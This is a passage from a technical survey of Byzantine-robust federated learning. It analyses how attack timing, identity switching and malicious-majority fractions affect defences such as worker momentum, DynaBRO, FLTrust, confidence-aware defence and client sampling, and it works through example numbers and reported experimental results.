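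When a server compares accumulated gradients, an intermittent attack takes longer to detect but also does less harm. A client that attacks in one round out of ten falls behind the honest clients a tenth as fast and moves the model a tenth as much on average. In the earlier Safeguard example, the client would need about 2,400 rounds to cross the limit of 240, but the window is only 400 rounds, so the server would never remove it. However, the 20 malicious clients would lower the average gradient by only 0.02 per round instead of 0.2, and training would still move in the right direction.

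Loss-trend monitoring temporarily reduces a client's weight when the server flags it. If the server keeps flagging the client before its penalty runs out, the client never regains its full weight. A client that the server flags less often returns to full weight between attacks.

### Identity switching and the length of memory

Intermittent attacks are a greater problem for momentum if different clients are malicious at different times. According to Dorfman and colleagues, this can happen when an attacker switches clients to avoid detection, hardware fails temporarily, or a software update opens or closes a security hole.

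Worker momentum gives the newest gradient a weight of $1-\beta$, and each older gradient has $\beta$ times the weight of the one after it. The average covers about $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds, because that many gradients would make up the whole average if each had the newest one's weight. This is 10 rounds for $\beta=0.9$ and 100 for $\beta=0.99$. Older gradients still contribute, and when $\beta=0.99$ the latest 100 make up only 63 per cent of the average.

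These are rounds in which the client takes part, so client sampling stretches the memory over more rounds of training.

A client that turns honest still sends an average containing its old malicious gradients. Suppose the true gradient stays constant, malicious clients reverse it, and a client turns malicious for 100 rounds after a long honest period. With $\beta = 0.99$, its running average is then $0.366 - 0.634 \approx -0.27$ times the true gradient. After the client turns honest, the average keeps the wrong sign for another 23 rounds. With $\beta = 0.9$, it does so for only six rounds.

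Dorfman and colleagues tested this effect on MNIST with 17 clients. Every $K$ rounds, they randomly chose eight clients to be malicious. Malicious clients reversed their gradients, and the server used the trimmed mean. Dorfman and colleagues had expected momentum to break down when $K$ is close to $1/(1-\beta)$. Momentum with $\beta=0.99$ failed at $K=100$, while $\beta=0.9$ still performed well at $K=20$. Accuracy fell as switching became more frequent, and it fell more with the larger $\beta$.

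Switching is so harmful here because clients that were recently malicious still have misleading averages. After each switch, about four of the nine honest clients were malicious in the previous period. Until their averages regain the correct sign, they and the eight currently malicious clients make up 12 of the 17 clients. With very frequent switching, every client's history mixes honest and reversed gradients in a ratio of nine to eight. The averages are then around $1/17$ of the true gradient, and comparing them is of little use to the server.

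Safeguard has a similar weakness. It can tolerate switches at the end of a window, but Dorfman and colleagues point out that there is no reason for switches to happen only then.

### DynaBRO

Dorfman and colleagues propose DynaBRO, a method that gets the benefit of averaging many gradients without relying on earlier rounds.

1. The server draws a random number $J$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on.
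2. Each client computes $2^J$ gradients of the current model on different random examples.
3. The server applies a robust rule, such as the median, three times: to one gradient from each client, to each client's average over $2^{J-1}$ gradients, and to each client's average over all $2^J$. This gives the vectors $\hat g^0$, $\hat g^{J-1}$ and $\hat g^J$.
4. The server moves the model using
$$g = \hat g^0 + 2^J\big(\hat g^J - \hat g^{J-1}\big).$$

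If $2^J$ exceeds the total number of rounds $T$, the server uses $\hat g^0$ alone. The largest permitted $J$ is therefore $J_{\max}$, which is $\log_2 T$ rounded down.

The factor $2^J$ exactly offsets the probability of drawing $J$, so the expected value of the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}[\hat g^0] + \sum_{j=1}^{J_{\max}} \mathbb{E}\big[\hat g^j - \hat g^{j-1}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat g^{J_{\max}}\big].$$

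The intermediate terms cancel, so on average the server moves the model as if every client had used the largest batch in every round. This leaves malicious clients very little noise in which to hide a bias. For 1,000 rounds, that batch contains 512 gradients, but each client computes only about 15 per round on average, because large values of $J$ are rare. The drawback is that the server occasionally multiplies a difference by a large factor, which adds noise and makes the variance of the steps grow in proportion to $\log T$.

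Dorfman and colleagues describe the gradients of a round as a short history of about $\log T$ steps. But these gradients all come from the current round, so DynaBRO is a horizontal defence by Wang and colleagues' definition. Like larger batches, it gets below the error floor for single-round rules by reducing the noise, but it needs much less computation. Changes of identity between rounds do not affect it.

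The method can still fail if a client switches between honest and malicious behaviour while computing its gradients for a round. In data poisoning, for example, a client's random sample may contain both clean and poisoned examples. A few malicious gradients could then make $\hat g^J$ and $\hat g^{J-1}$ differ sharply, and the server would multiply the difference by up to 512. DynaBRO therefore includes a fail-safe filter. When clients do not switch during the round, the distance between the two vectors should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{2^J}$. If the distance exceeds a limit that shrinks at this rate, the server discards the difference and uses only $\hat g^0$.

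With the filter, Dorfman and colleagues prove that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(w^t)\|^2 \;\lesssim\; V\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{T}} + V^2\gamma\,\frac{S}{T},$$

where $S$ is the number of rounds in which clients change partway through, $V$ is an upper limit on the noise in any honest gradient, and $\gamma$ depends on the robust rule and the number of clients. The sign $\lesssim$ hides logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the loss. If $S$ is of order $\sqrt T$, the second term shrinks as fast as the first, so the changes do not slow convergence by more than a constant factor. For 10,000 rounds, this means about 100 such rounds, ignoring constants. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to $S$.

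Worker momentum has no comparable tolerance. Dorfman and colleagues construct an attack that defeats it with only about $\sqrt T$ rounds of switching. They leave open whether a similar filter could protect momentum.

If clients can switch in every round and each computes one gradient per round, the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to every method, because client labels no longer carry any information. The lower bound does not apply to DynaBRO when clients switch only between rounds, because each client then computes several gradients before it can switch. If clients also switched partway through every round, $S$ would equal $T$ and DynaBRO's error bound would never shrink.

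DynaBRO's accuracy in the MNIST test was stable for every value of $K$, from 5 rounds to no switching at all. Every method used the same total number of gradient computations. However, the experiments left out the fail-safe filter, so they are evidence only for the estimator.

A second test used CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and median aggregation. In each round, every honest client had a fixed probability of becoming malicious for a set number of rounds, and up to 18 clients could be malicious at once. Malicious clients used inner-product manipulation. The table adds the long-run fraction of clients that would be malicious under these settings without the cap.

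| Probability of turning malicious | Length of each attack | Approximate malicious fraction | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 rounds | 9% | Momentum with $\beta = 0.9$, slightly |
| 1% | 50 rounds | 33% | DynaBRO, clearly |
| 5% | 10 rounds | 33% | DynaBRO, clearly |

The first result, which Dorfman and colleagues call surprising, suggests that a short memory can cope with some switching when few clients are malicious. In the other two settings, malicious clients sometimes formed a majority. DynaBRO's advantage there coincides with a larger malicious fraction, so this test, unlike the MNIST test, does not isolate the effect of switching.

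The guarantees also assume IID data. Dorfman and colleagues note that applying DynaBRO directly to non-IID data gives weaker bounds.

### Slow and consistent attacks

Comparing accumulated gradients across clients helps most against an attack that pushes the model gently in the same direction throughout training. Comparing a client only with its own past can miss such an attack, because nothing changes suddenly. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) found that malicious updates that stay consistent across rounds defeat FLDetector's consistency check.

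### Timing and the three families of defence

The table compares how the timing of an attack affects each family.

| Timing | Compares clients within one round | Compares clients on accumulated history | Compares a client with its own past |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first round | Works at full strength immediately | Improves as the gap between clients grows | May accept malicious updates as the standard |
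| After a long good record | Responds as usual | Momentum gives no credit for the record; averages over all of training respond slowly | Detects sudden changes well, gradual ones less well |
| Backdoor in one round | Works only if the update stands out | Momentum adds little; Safeguard removes the client too late | Can reject a sudden change, unless it averages scores over many rounds |
| Identity switching | Unaffected if the malicious fraction in each round stays low | Fails if clients switch faster than old gradients fade | Unreliable if the history mixes honest and malicious updates |
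| Slow and consistent | Misses a bias within the noise | Works best, if identities are fixed and data are similar | Misses a constant bias |

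## The fraction of honest participants

A server that compares clients with each other, within a round or over many rounds, can detect only which of them disagree, so it has to assume that most are honest. If most are malicious, the server rejects the honest ones, no matter when the attack begins.

### Six malicious clients out of ten

Suppose four honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, with an average of 1.0, and six malicious clients each send −5. The fifth and sixth values in sorted order are both −5, so the median is −5. A trimmed mean of ten values can drop at most four at each end, and the two that remain are both −5. Krum scores each update by adding up the distances to its $n-b-2$ nearest neighbours, here two. Every malicious update has five others at distance zero, so it scores 0, and Krum selects one of the malicious updates.

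With three malicious clients, the median stayed at 0.85 however extreme their values were, but five are enough to ruin it. If the honest values are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the five malicious clients send −5, the median is −2.1, halfway between −5 and 0.8, and it falls further if they send a lower number. Six malicious clients can set the median to any value they choose.

### Two groups that could each be honest

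No aggregation rule can limit the error when half of the clients are malicious. Suppose five of ten clients send 1 and the other five send −5. The right answer is 1 if the first group is honest and −5 if the second group is. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule returns the same result, which is at least 3 away from one of the two answers. If the groups are a distance $D$ apart, the error is at least $D/2$ in one of the cases, and malicious clients can make $D$ as large as they like.

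A larger fraction of malicious clients can form more groups that each look like the honest group. If 80 of 100 clients are malicious, they can form four such groups of 20. Even if the server were given the exact number of honest clients, it would have five equally plausible candidates for the honest group.

Karimireddy and colleagues state in a theorem that the error of any aggregation rule can be unbounded when $\delta$ exceeds one half. The definition of robustness with a constant $c$ leads to the same limit. Suppose all the clients in one group of $n-b$ send the same vector, and all those in a separate group of $n-b$ send a different one. The spread within each group is zero, so the rule would have to return both vectors at once. Two such groups fit among $n$ clients when $b \ge n/2$.

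Performance can suffer well before that point. According to *Fixing by Mixing*, the constant $c$ of any rule is at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$. This lower bound is 0.33 when 20 per cent of clients are malicious, 2 at 40 per cent and 24.5 at 49 per cent.

Some proofs hold only for a much smaller fraction of dishonest participants. The guarantee for centred clipping ends at 10 per cent because each clipping step multiplies one term in the error bound by $9.7\delta$, where $\delta$ is the dishonest fraction, and this factor is below 1 only if $\delta$ is below about 0.103. Karimireddy and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis could bring the limit closer to one half.

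### Whether history removes the limit

Worker momentum reduces the noise that hides a bias, but it does not change how many clients are honest or malicious. Suppose 40 honest clients have a true gradient of 0.1 and 60 malicious clients send −0.9. With $\beta = 0.99$, the honest averages settle close to 0.1 and the two groups become easy to tell apart, but the median is still −0.9 because most of the clients are malicious.

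Safeguard would make this case worse. With the thresholds from the earlier example, the two groups' totals grow so far apart that only a malicious client can serve as the reference. After about 240 rounds, the server would remove all 40 honest clients and then average only malicious updates.

Testing clients against their own past does not avoid this problem, even though the server does not have to count anyone. The argument about two groups applies to whole histories as well as to single rounds. Suppose 60 clients train as instructed on wrongly labelled data and 40 do the same on correctly labelled data. Both groups produce consistent records, and the server cannot tell from them which labels are right.

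In the one-parameter example used for FLDetector, clients with poisoned data pass the test. If they make up 60 per cent of clients and the server averages all updates, the model settles at $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times (-3) = -0.6$ instead of 3.

VERT's claimed ability to work above one half therefore depends on how malicious clients behave. Wang and colleagues assume that honest updates are predictable and malicious ones irregular, yet they write that VERT needs no unrealistic assumptions about the attacker. But their threat model gives the attacker full control of the malicious clients and knowledge of the honest updates, so malicious updates could be regular too. It also lets the attacker distort training data, which is a simple way to produce consistent but harmful updates.

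A defence can also get around the limit if every client starts out honest. A sudden change then stands out against their earlier records, even when an attacker takes control of 80 per cent of the clients at once, but gradual changes remain hard to detect.

FoolsGold, too, can cope with a malicious majority only if its assumption about the similarity of sybils holds.

### Trusted data on the server

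A server with its own clean data can work out which group is honest. In the example with six malicious clients, it might train on that data and obtain an update of 0.8. The four values around 1 are much closer to this than the six at −5, and the comparison doesn't depend on how many clients sent each value.

FLTrust (2021) works on this principle. The server computes an update from a small clean dataset and gives less weight to clients whose updates point in a different direction. Wang and colleagues object that the dataset must be completely clean and have the same distribution as the clients' data, which they consider unrealistic. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, add that representative examples may resemble the clients' private data, so storing them on the server raises privacy concerns.

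How serious these objections are depends on the task. A company that trains a keyboard model could write or buy clean text. For a group of hospitals, the server's examples might include no cases of a rare disease. The one hospital that treats it would then lose influence because its update points in an unusual direction. Yue and colleagues' method, which chooses between rules by their loss on 100 trusted examples, has the same weakness.

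### A defence tested with 75 per cent malicious clients

Confidence-aware defence (CAD) is a four-step method that needs neither a history nor trusted data. Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* that any attack makes a local model less certain of its predictions.

1. Each client computes a confidence score for each of its training examples from the model's loss $\ell$ on that example,
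$$\sigma = \exp\!\Big(-W\big(\tfrac12 \max\big(-\tfrac2e,\ \tfrac{\ell - \log C}{\lambda}\big)\big)\Big),$$
where $C$ is the number of classes, $\lambda$ is a fixed setting and $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $x e^x$. The score is 1 if the loss equals that of guessing evenly among the classes. It rises to at most 2.72 for lower losses and falls towards 0 for higher ones.
2. The client averages its scores and sends the result to the server with its model.
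3. The server rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, splits the clients into two groups by score and treats the group with the higher scores as honest.
4. It averages the models of that group, giving more weight to clients with more data and higher confidence.

Step 3 does not use group size, so the server can reject a majority. Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues tested CAD with 50 clients and non-IID data over 200 rounds. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attackers knew the honest updates. The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks keep malicious updates within the distances among honest ones. The "best other" row gives the highest result among five earlier defences, including FLDetector and DeFL.

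| Malicious clients | Defence | Min-Max | Min-Sum | *A Little Is Enough* | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Plain average | 55.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 | 68.3 |
| | Best other | 69.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| | CAD | 69.9 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.4 |
| 50% | Plain average | 19.0 | 21.4 | 12.9 | 62.9 |
| | Best other | 23.6 | 48.3 | 23.2 | 63.0 |
| | CAD | 64.0 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| 75% | Plain average | 16.7 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 50.5 |
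| | Best other | 20.1 | 19.4 | 16.1 | 54.4 |
| | CAD | 57.0 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 57.7 |

CAD's accuracy hardly depends on the attack, which suggests that the server removed nearly all malicious clients every time. If so, accuracy probably fell from about 70 to 57 per cent because the number of honest clients shrank from about 38 to about 12.

However, the experiment made the task easy because the malicious clients reported their confidence truthfully. In the tests of model poisoning, each malicious client ran its manipulated model on its own training data and sent the server the resulting score. A client that falsifies its update could also falsify this score, and a high score would give it extra weight in step 4. Karimireddy and colleagues' objection to reputation schemes that trust clients' own statistics applies here too. The server could compute the scores itself only if it had suitable data,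 which FLTrust assumes it has.

Truthful scores would not always be enough either. Shuffled labels are random, so a model cannot learn a rule that predicts them. If malicious clients instead labelled every cat as a dog, the labels would follow a simple rule, and their models could become as confident as those of honest clients. The tests did not include such an attack.

The published accuracy figures also start at 25 per cent malicious clients. Step 3 produces two groups even if every client is honest, so without an attack the server would probably exclude honest clients whose data are hard to learn.

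The last column of the table shows that a malicious majority does not always ruin training. Plain averaging still reached 50.5 per cent when 75 per cent of the clients shuffled their labels. Random labels push the model in no consistent direction, so their effects partly cancel, while the correct labels all support the same model. The one-half limit applies to attackers who coordinate.

### Guessing the number of malicious clients

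Many defences require a rough estimate of how large the honest majority is, even when there is one. The trimmed mean and Krum take the number of malicious clients as a setting. Chen and colleagues analysed what happens when the server is configured for $\hat b$ malicious clients but there are actually $b$.

If $\hat b$ is too low, there is no guarantee. For example, if four values are extreme in the same direction, a trimmed mean that drops three values at each end still includes one of them, and that value can be arbitrarily large. Chen and colleagues prove that training can then diverge, with the loss growing without limit.

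If $\hat b$ is too high, the rule still works, but no rule built to resist $\hat b$ malicious clients can have a constant below

$$\frac{\hat b}{n - b - \hat b}.$$

An example with ten honest clients shows where this comes from. Seven of them send 0, and three with unusual data send 1. If the server allows for three malicious clients, its rule has to return 0, because the three unusual clients might be malicious and the other seven agree exactly. The true average is 0.3, so the squared error is 0.09. The spread of the ten values is 0.21, so the ratio of error to spread is $3/7$, which matches the formula for $\hat b = 3$ and $b = 0$. Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit.

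Chen and colleagues then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. Malicious clients sent large random numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with strongly non-IID data before the slash and nearly IID data after it.

| Assumed number $\hat b$ | No malicious clients | Four malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 / 80.2 | 10.0 / 10.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 / 79.6 | 9.2 / 9.9 |
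| 3 | 51.9 / 78.3 | 11.5 / 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 / 77.9 | 54.6 / 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 / 77.7 | 49.8 / 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 / 77.9 | 43.7 / 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of malicious clients by one lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points with strongly non-IID data, while overestimating it by one lowered accuracy by five. Underestimating by one does so much harm because the model has so many parameters. For each parameter, the four malicious clients' random values all fall on the same side of the honest values with probability 1/8. Dropping three values at each end then leaves one random value in the average, so about an eighth of the model's parameters receive a large random error in every round.

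When the data are nearly IID and the right value of $\hat b$ is uncertain, the server should therefore use a high one, since even $\hat b = 7$ loses only about two points. With strongly non-IID data and no attackers, $\hat b = 7$ loses 22 points because the rule discards unusual clients' contributions.

Rules without this setting can have the same drawback. With 16 clients and $\hat b = 7$, the trimmed mean keeps only the two middle values in each coordinate, so it equals the coordinate-wise median. A server that uses the median therefore always defends against the largest possible minority of malicious clients. Dorfman and colleagues offer a version of DynaBRO that adapts its step size without knowing the malicious fraction, but it still requires that fraction to be below one half.

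### Malicious majorities in sampled rounds

Maric and Abbas show by calculation that a sampled round can have a malicious majority by chance even when most of the pool is honest. If 30 per cent of a large pool is malicious and the server samples ten clients per round, at least six of them are malicious in 4.7 per cent of rounds, or about nine rounds in 200. With 50 clients per round, a malicious majority occurs in about 0.1 per cent of rounds, and a 200-round training run has roughly a one-in-six chance of containing one.

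Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculate how many clients the server should sample to avoid such rounds altogether. For a pool with malicious fraction $\delta$ and $T$ rounds, every round has an honest majority with probability at least $p$ if the sample contains at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D} \right\rceil + 2 \quad\text{clients, where}\quad D = -\tfrac12 \ln\!\big(4\delta(1-\delta)\big).$$

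The quantity $D$ measures how far $\delta$ is from one half and shrinks to zero as $\delta$ approaches one half. The table applies the formula to 200 rounds and a probability of 99 per cent.

| Malicious fraction of the pool | 1% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | 9 | 25 | 53 | 132 | 556 | 2,249 |

The length of training affects the required sample size much less than the malicious fraction does. When 30 per cent of clients are malicious, training for ten times as many rounds requires sampling only about 26 more clients. Allouah and colleagues also prove that the formula is close to the best possible, since a sample smaller by more than a constant factor is too likely to have a malicious majority at some point.

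An experiment tested the effect on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, over 500 rounds. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. The formula gives 57 for these settings, about twice the observed threshold.

Sampling more clients than the minimum reduces the error further, up to a point, because the malicious share varies less from round to round. With 1,000 clients, 20 per cent of them malicious, and 500 rounds, the improvement levels off at about 185 clients per round. Without malicious clients, a larger sample keeps reducing the noise.

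The server can also limit the damage from a round with a malicious majority. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) proposes Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, a method in which the server keeps a running estimate of the gradient.

1. In most rounds, each sampled client computes its gradient at the new model and at the previous one, using the same examples, and sends the difference.
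2. The server shortens every difference that is longer than a fixed multiple of the model's last step. It combines the differences with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.
3. In a few randomly chosen rounds, a larger group of clients sends gradients computed on all their data, and the server replaces its estimate with a robust aggregate of these.

The clipping in step 2 works because honest differences are short. If the gradient changes by at most 2 for each unit the model moves, and the last step had length 0.01, an honest difference has length at most 0.02. With a clipping limit of 0.04, a round in which every sampled client is malicious can shift the estimate by only about 0.04.

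Step 3 does not use clipping, so the larger group needs an honest majority, which the server can guarantee only if most clients in the pool are honest. With 20 malicious clients among 100 and a rule that tolerates 40 per cent, a group of 50 is always safe, since at most 20 of its members can be malicious. The method thus tolerates temporary malicious majorities but still requires an honest majority in the pool. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) presents the method in the same form.

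Malinovsky and colleagues tested training with and without clipping on 20 clients, five of them malicious, with four clients taking part in each round. The malicious clients behaved honestly except when they were in the majority, when they pushed the model back towards its starting point. This happens in only about 3 per cent of rounds. Yet without clipping the model made no lasting progress, even though all clients had the same data and the server used a median with bucketing. With clipping, it converged to the exact solution.

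In further tests on MNIST with non-IID data, Malinovsky and colleagues added clipping to worker momentum, limiting how far each client's vector could be from the previous aggregate. They have no proof for this version. Without clipping, none of the robust rules withstood the same attack.

Allouah and colleagues criticise the method's guarantee for non-IID data because its bound on the error that remains after long training is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is now the probability of a round with the larger group. To keep computation manageable, $p$ has to be about one divided by the number of examples per client. With 500 examples on each phone, the bound would be about 500 times as large as with $p = 1$.

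### Clients that rarely return

Sampling also determines whether the server has any history to use. If the server samples 100 of 100,000 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, each client takes part once on average. About 37 per cent never take part, another 37 per cent take part once, and 26 per cent take part more than once. Fewer than 400 clients take part five times or more. VERT's window of ten earlier updates would almost certainly remain incomplete for every client.

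For the same reason, Allouah and colleagues consider it impractical to reduce noise with gradients from earlier rounds when the pool is much larger than the sample. They leave open whether another method could close the resulting gap between the error bound they can prove and the best possible error.

A client can still reduce noise within a round by training for longer. If each client takes $K$ local steps with a suitably small step size, the error caused by malicious clients is at most of order

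$$\hat\delta\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right),$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the malicious fraction that the server allows for in a round, $\sigma^2$ is the noise of a single gradient and $\zeta^2$ measures the differences between honest clients' data. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, raising $K$ from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. The second term does not shrink with $K$, so longer local training helps less when the data are strongly non-IID.

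In cross-silo training, the server has plenty of history but few clients. With 20 hospitals, each intrusion raises the malicious fraction by 5 percentage points, so ten intrusions bring it to one half.

### Malicious fractions in practice

The malicious fractions in these experiments are assumed, not measured in deployed systems. Wang and colleagues justify their focus on malicious majorities by noting that federations usually have many clients, so an attacker may be able to control many of them. Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues write that fractions above 25 per cent can occur in practice but give no measured example.

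A large number of malicious clients can still be a small fraction of the pool. If a pool has 100,000 honest clients, an attacker would have to add about 1,010 fake ones to make up 1 per cent of it, and 100,000 to make up half. This may be feasible if anyone can create accounts automatically, and much harder if each client needs a verified device.

An attacker might also gain a majority by exploiting a flaw in software that all clients share. The compromised clients would have records of honest behaviour from before the attack, so this is the most plausible case in which testing each client against its own past could withstand a malicious majority. The test would work only if the same clients took part often enough to have a record.

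Li, Liu and colleagues estimate that malicious clients usually make up less than 1 per cent of production systems, so the server may instead prepare for far more of them than there are. If one client in 100 is malicious and the server allows for 40, the lower limit on the constant $c$ rises from 0.01 to 0.68. With non-IID data, that protection could reduce accuracy more than the malicious client would. Even a low fraction does not rule out backdoors, which may need only one malicious client.
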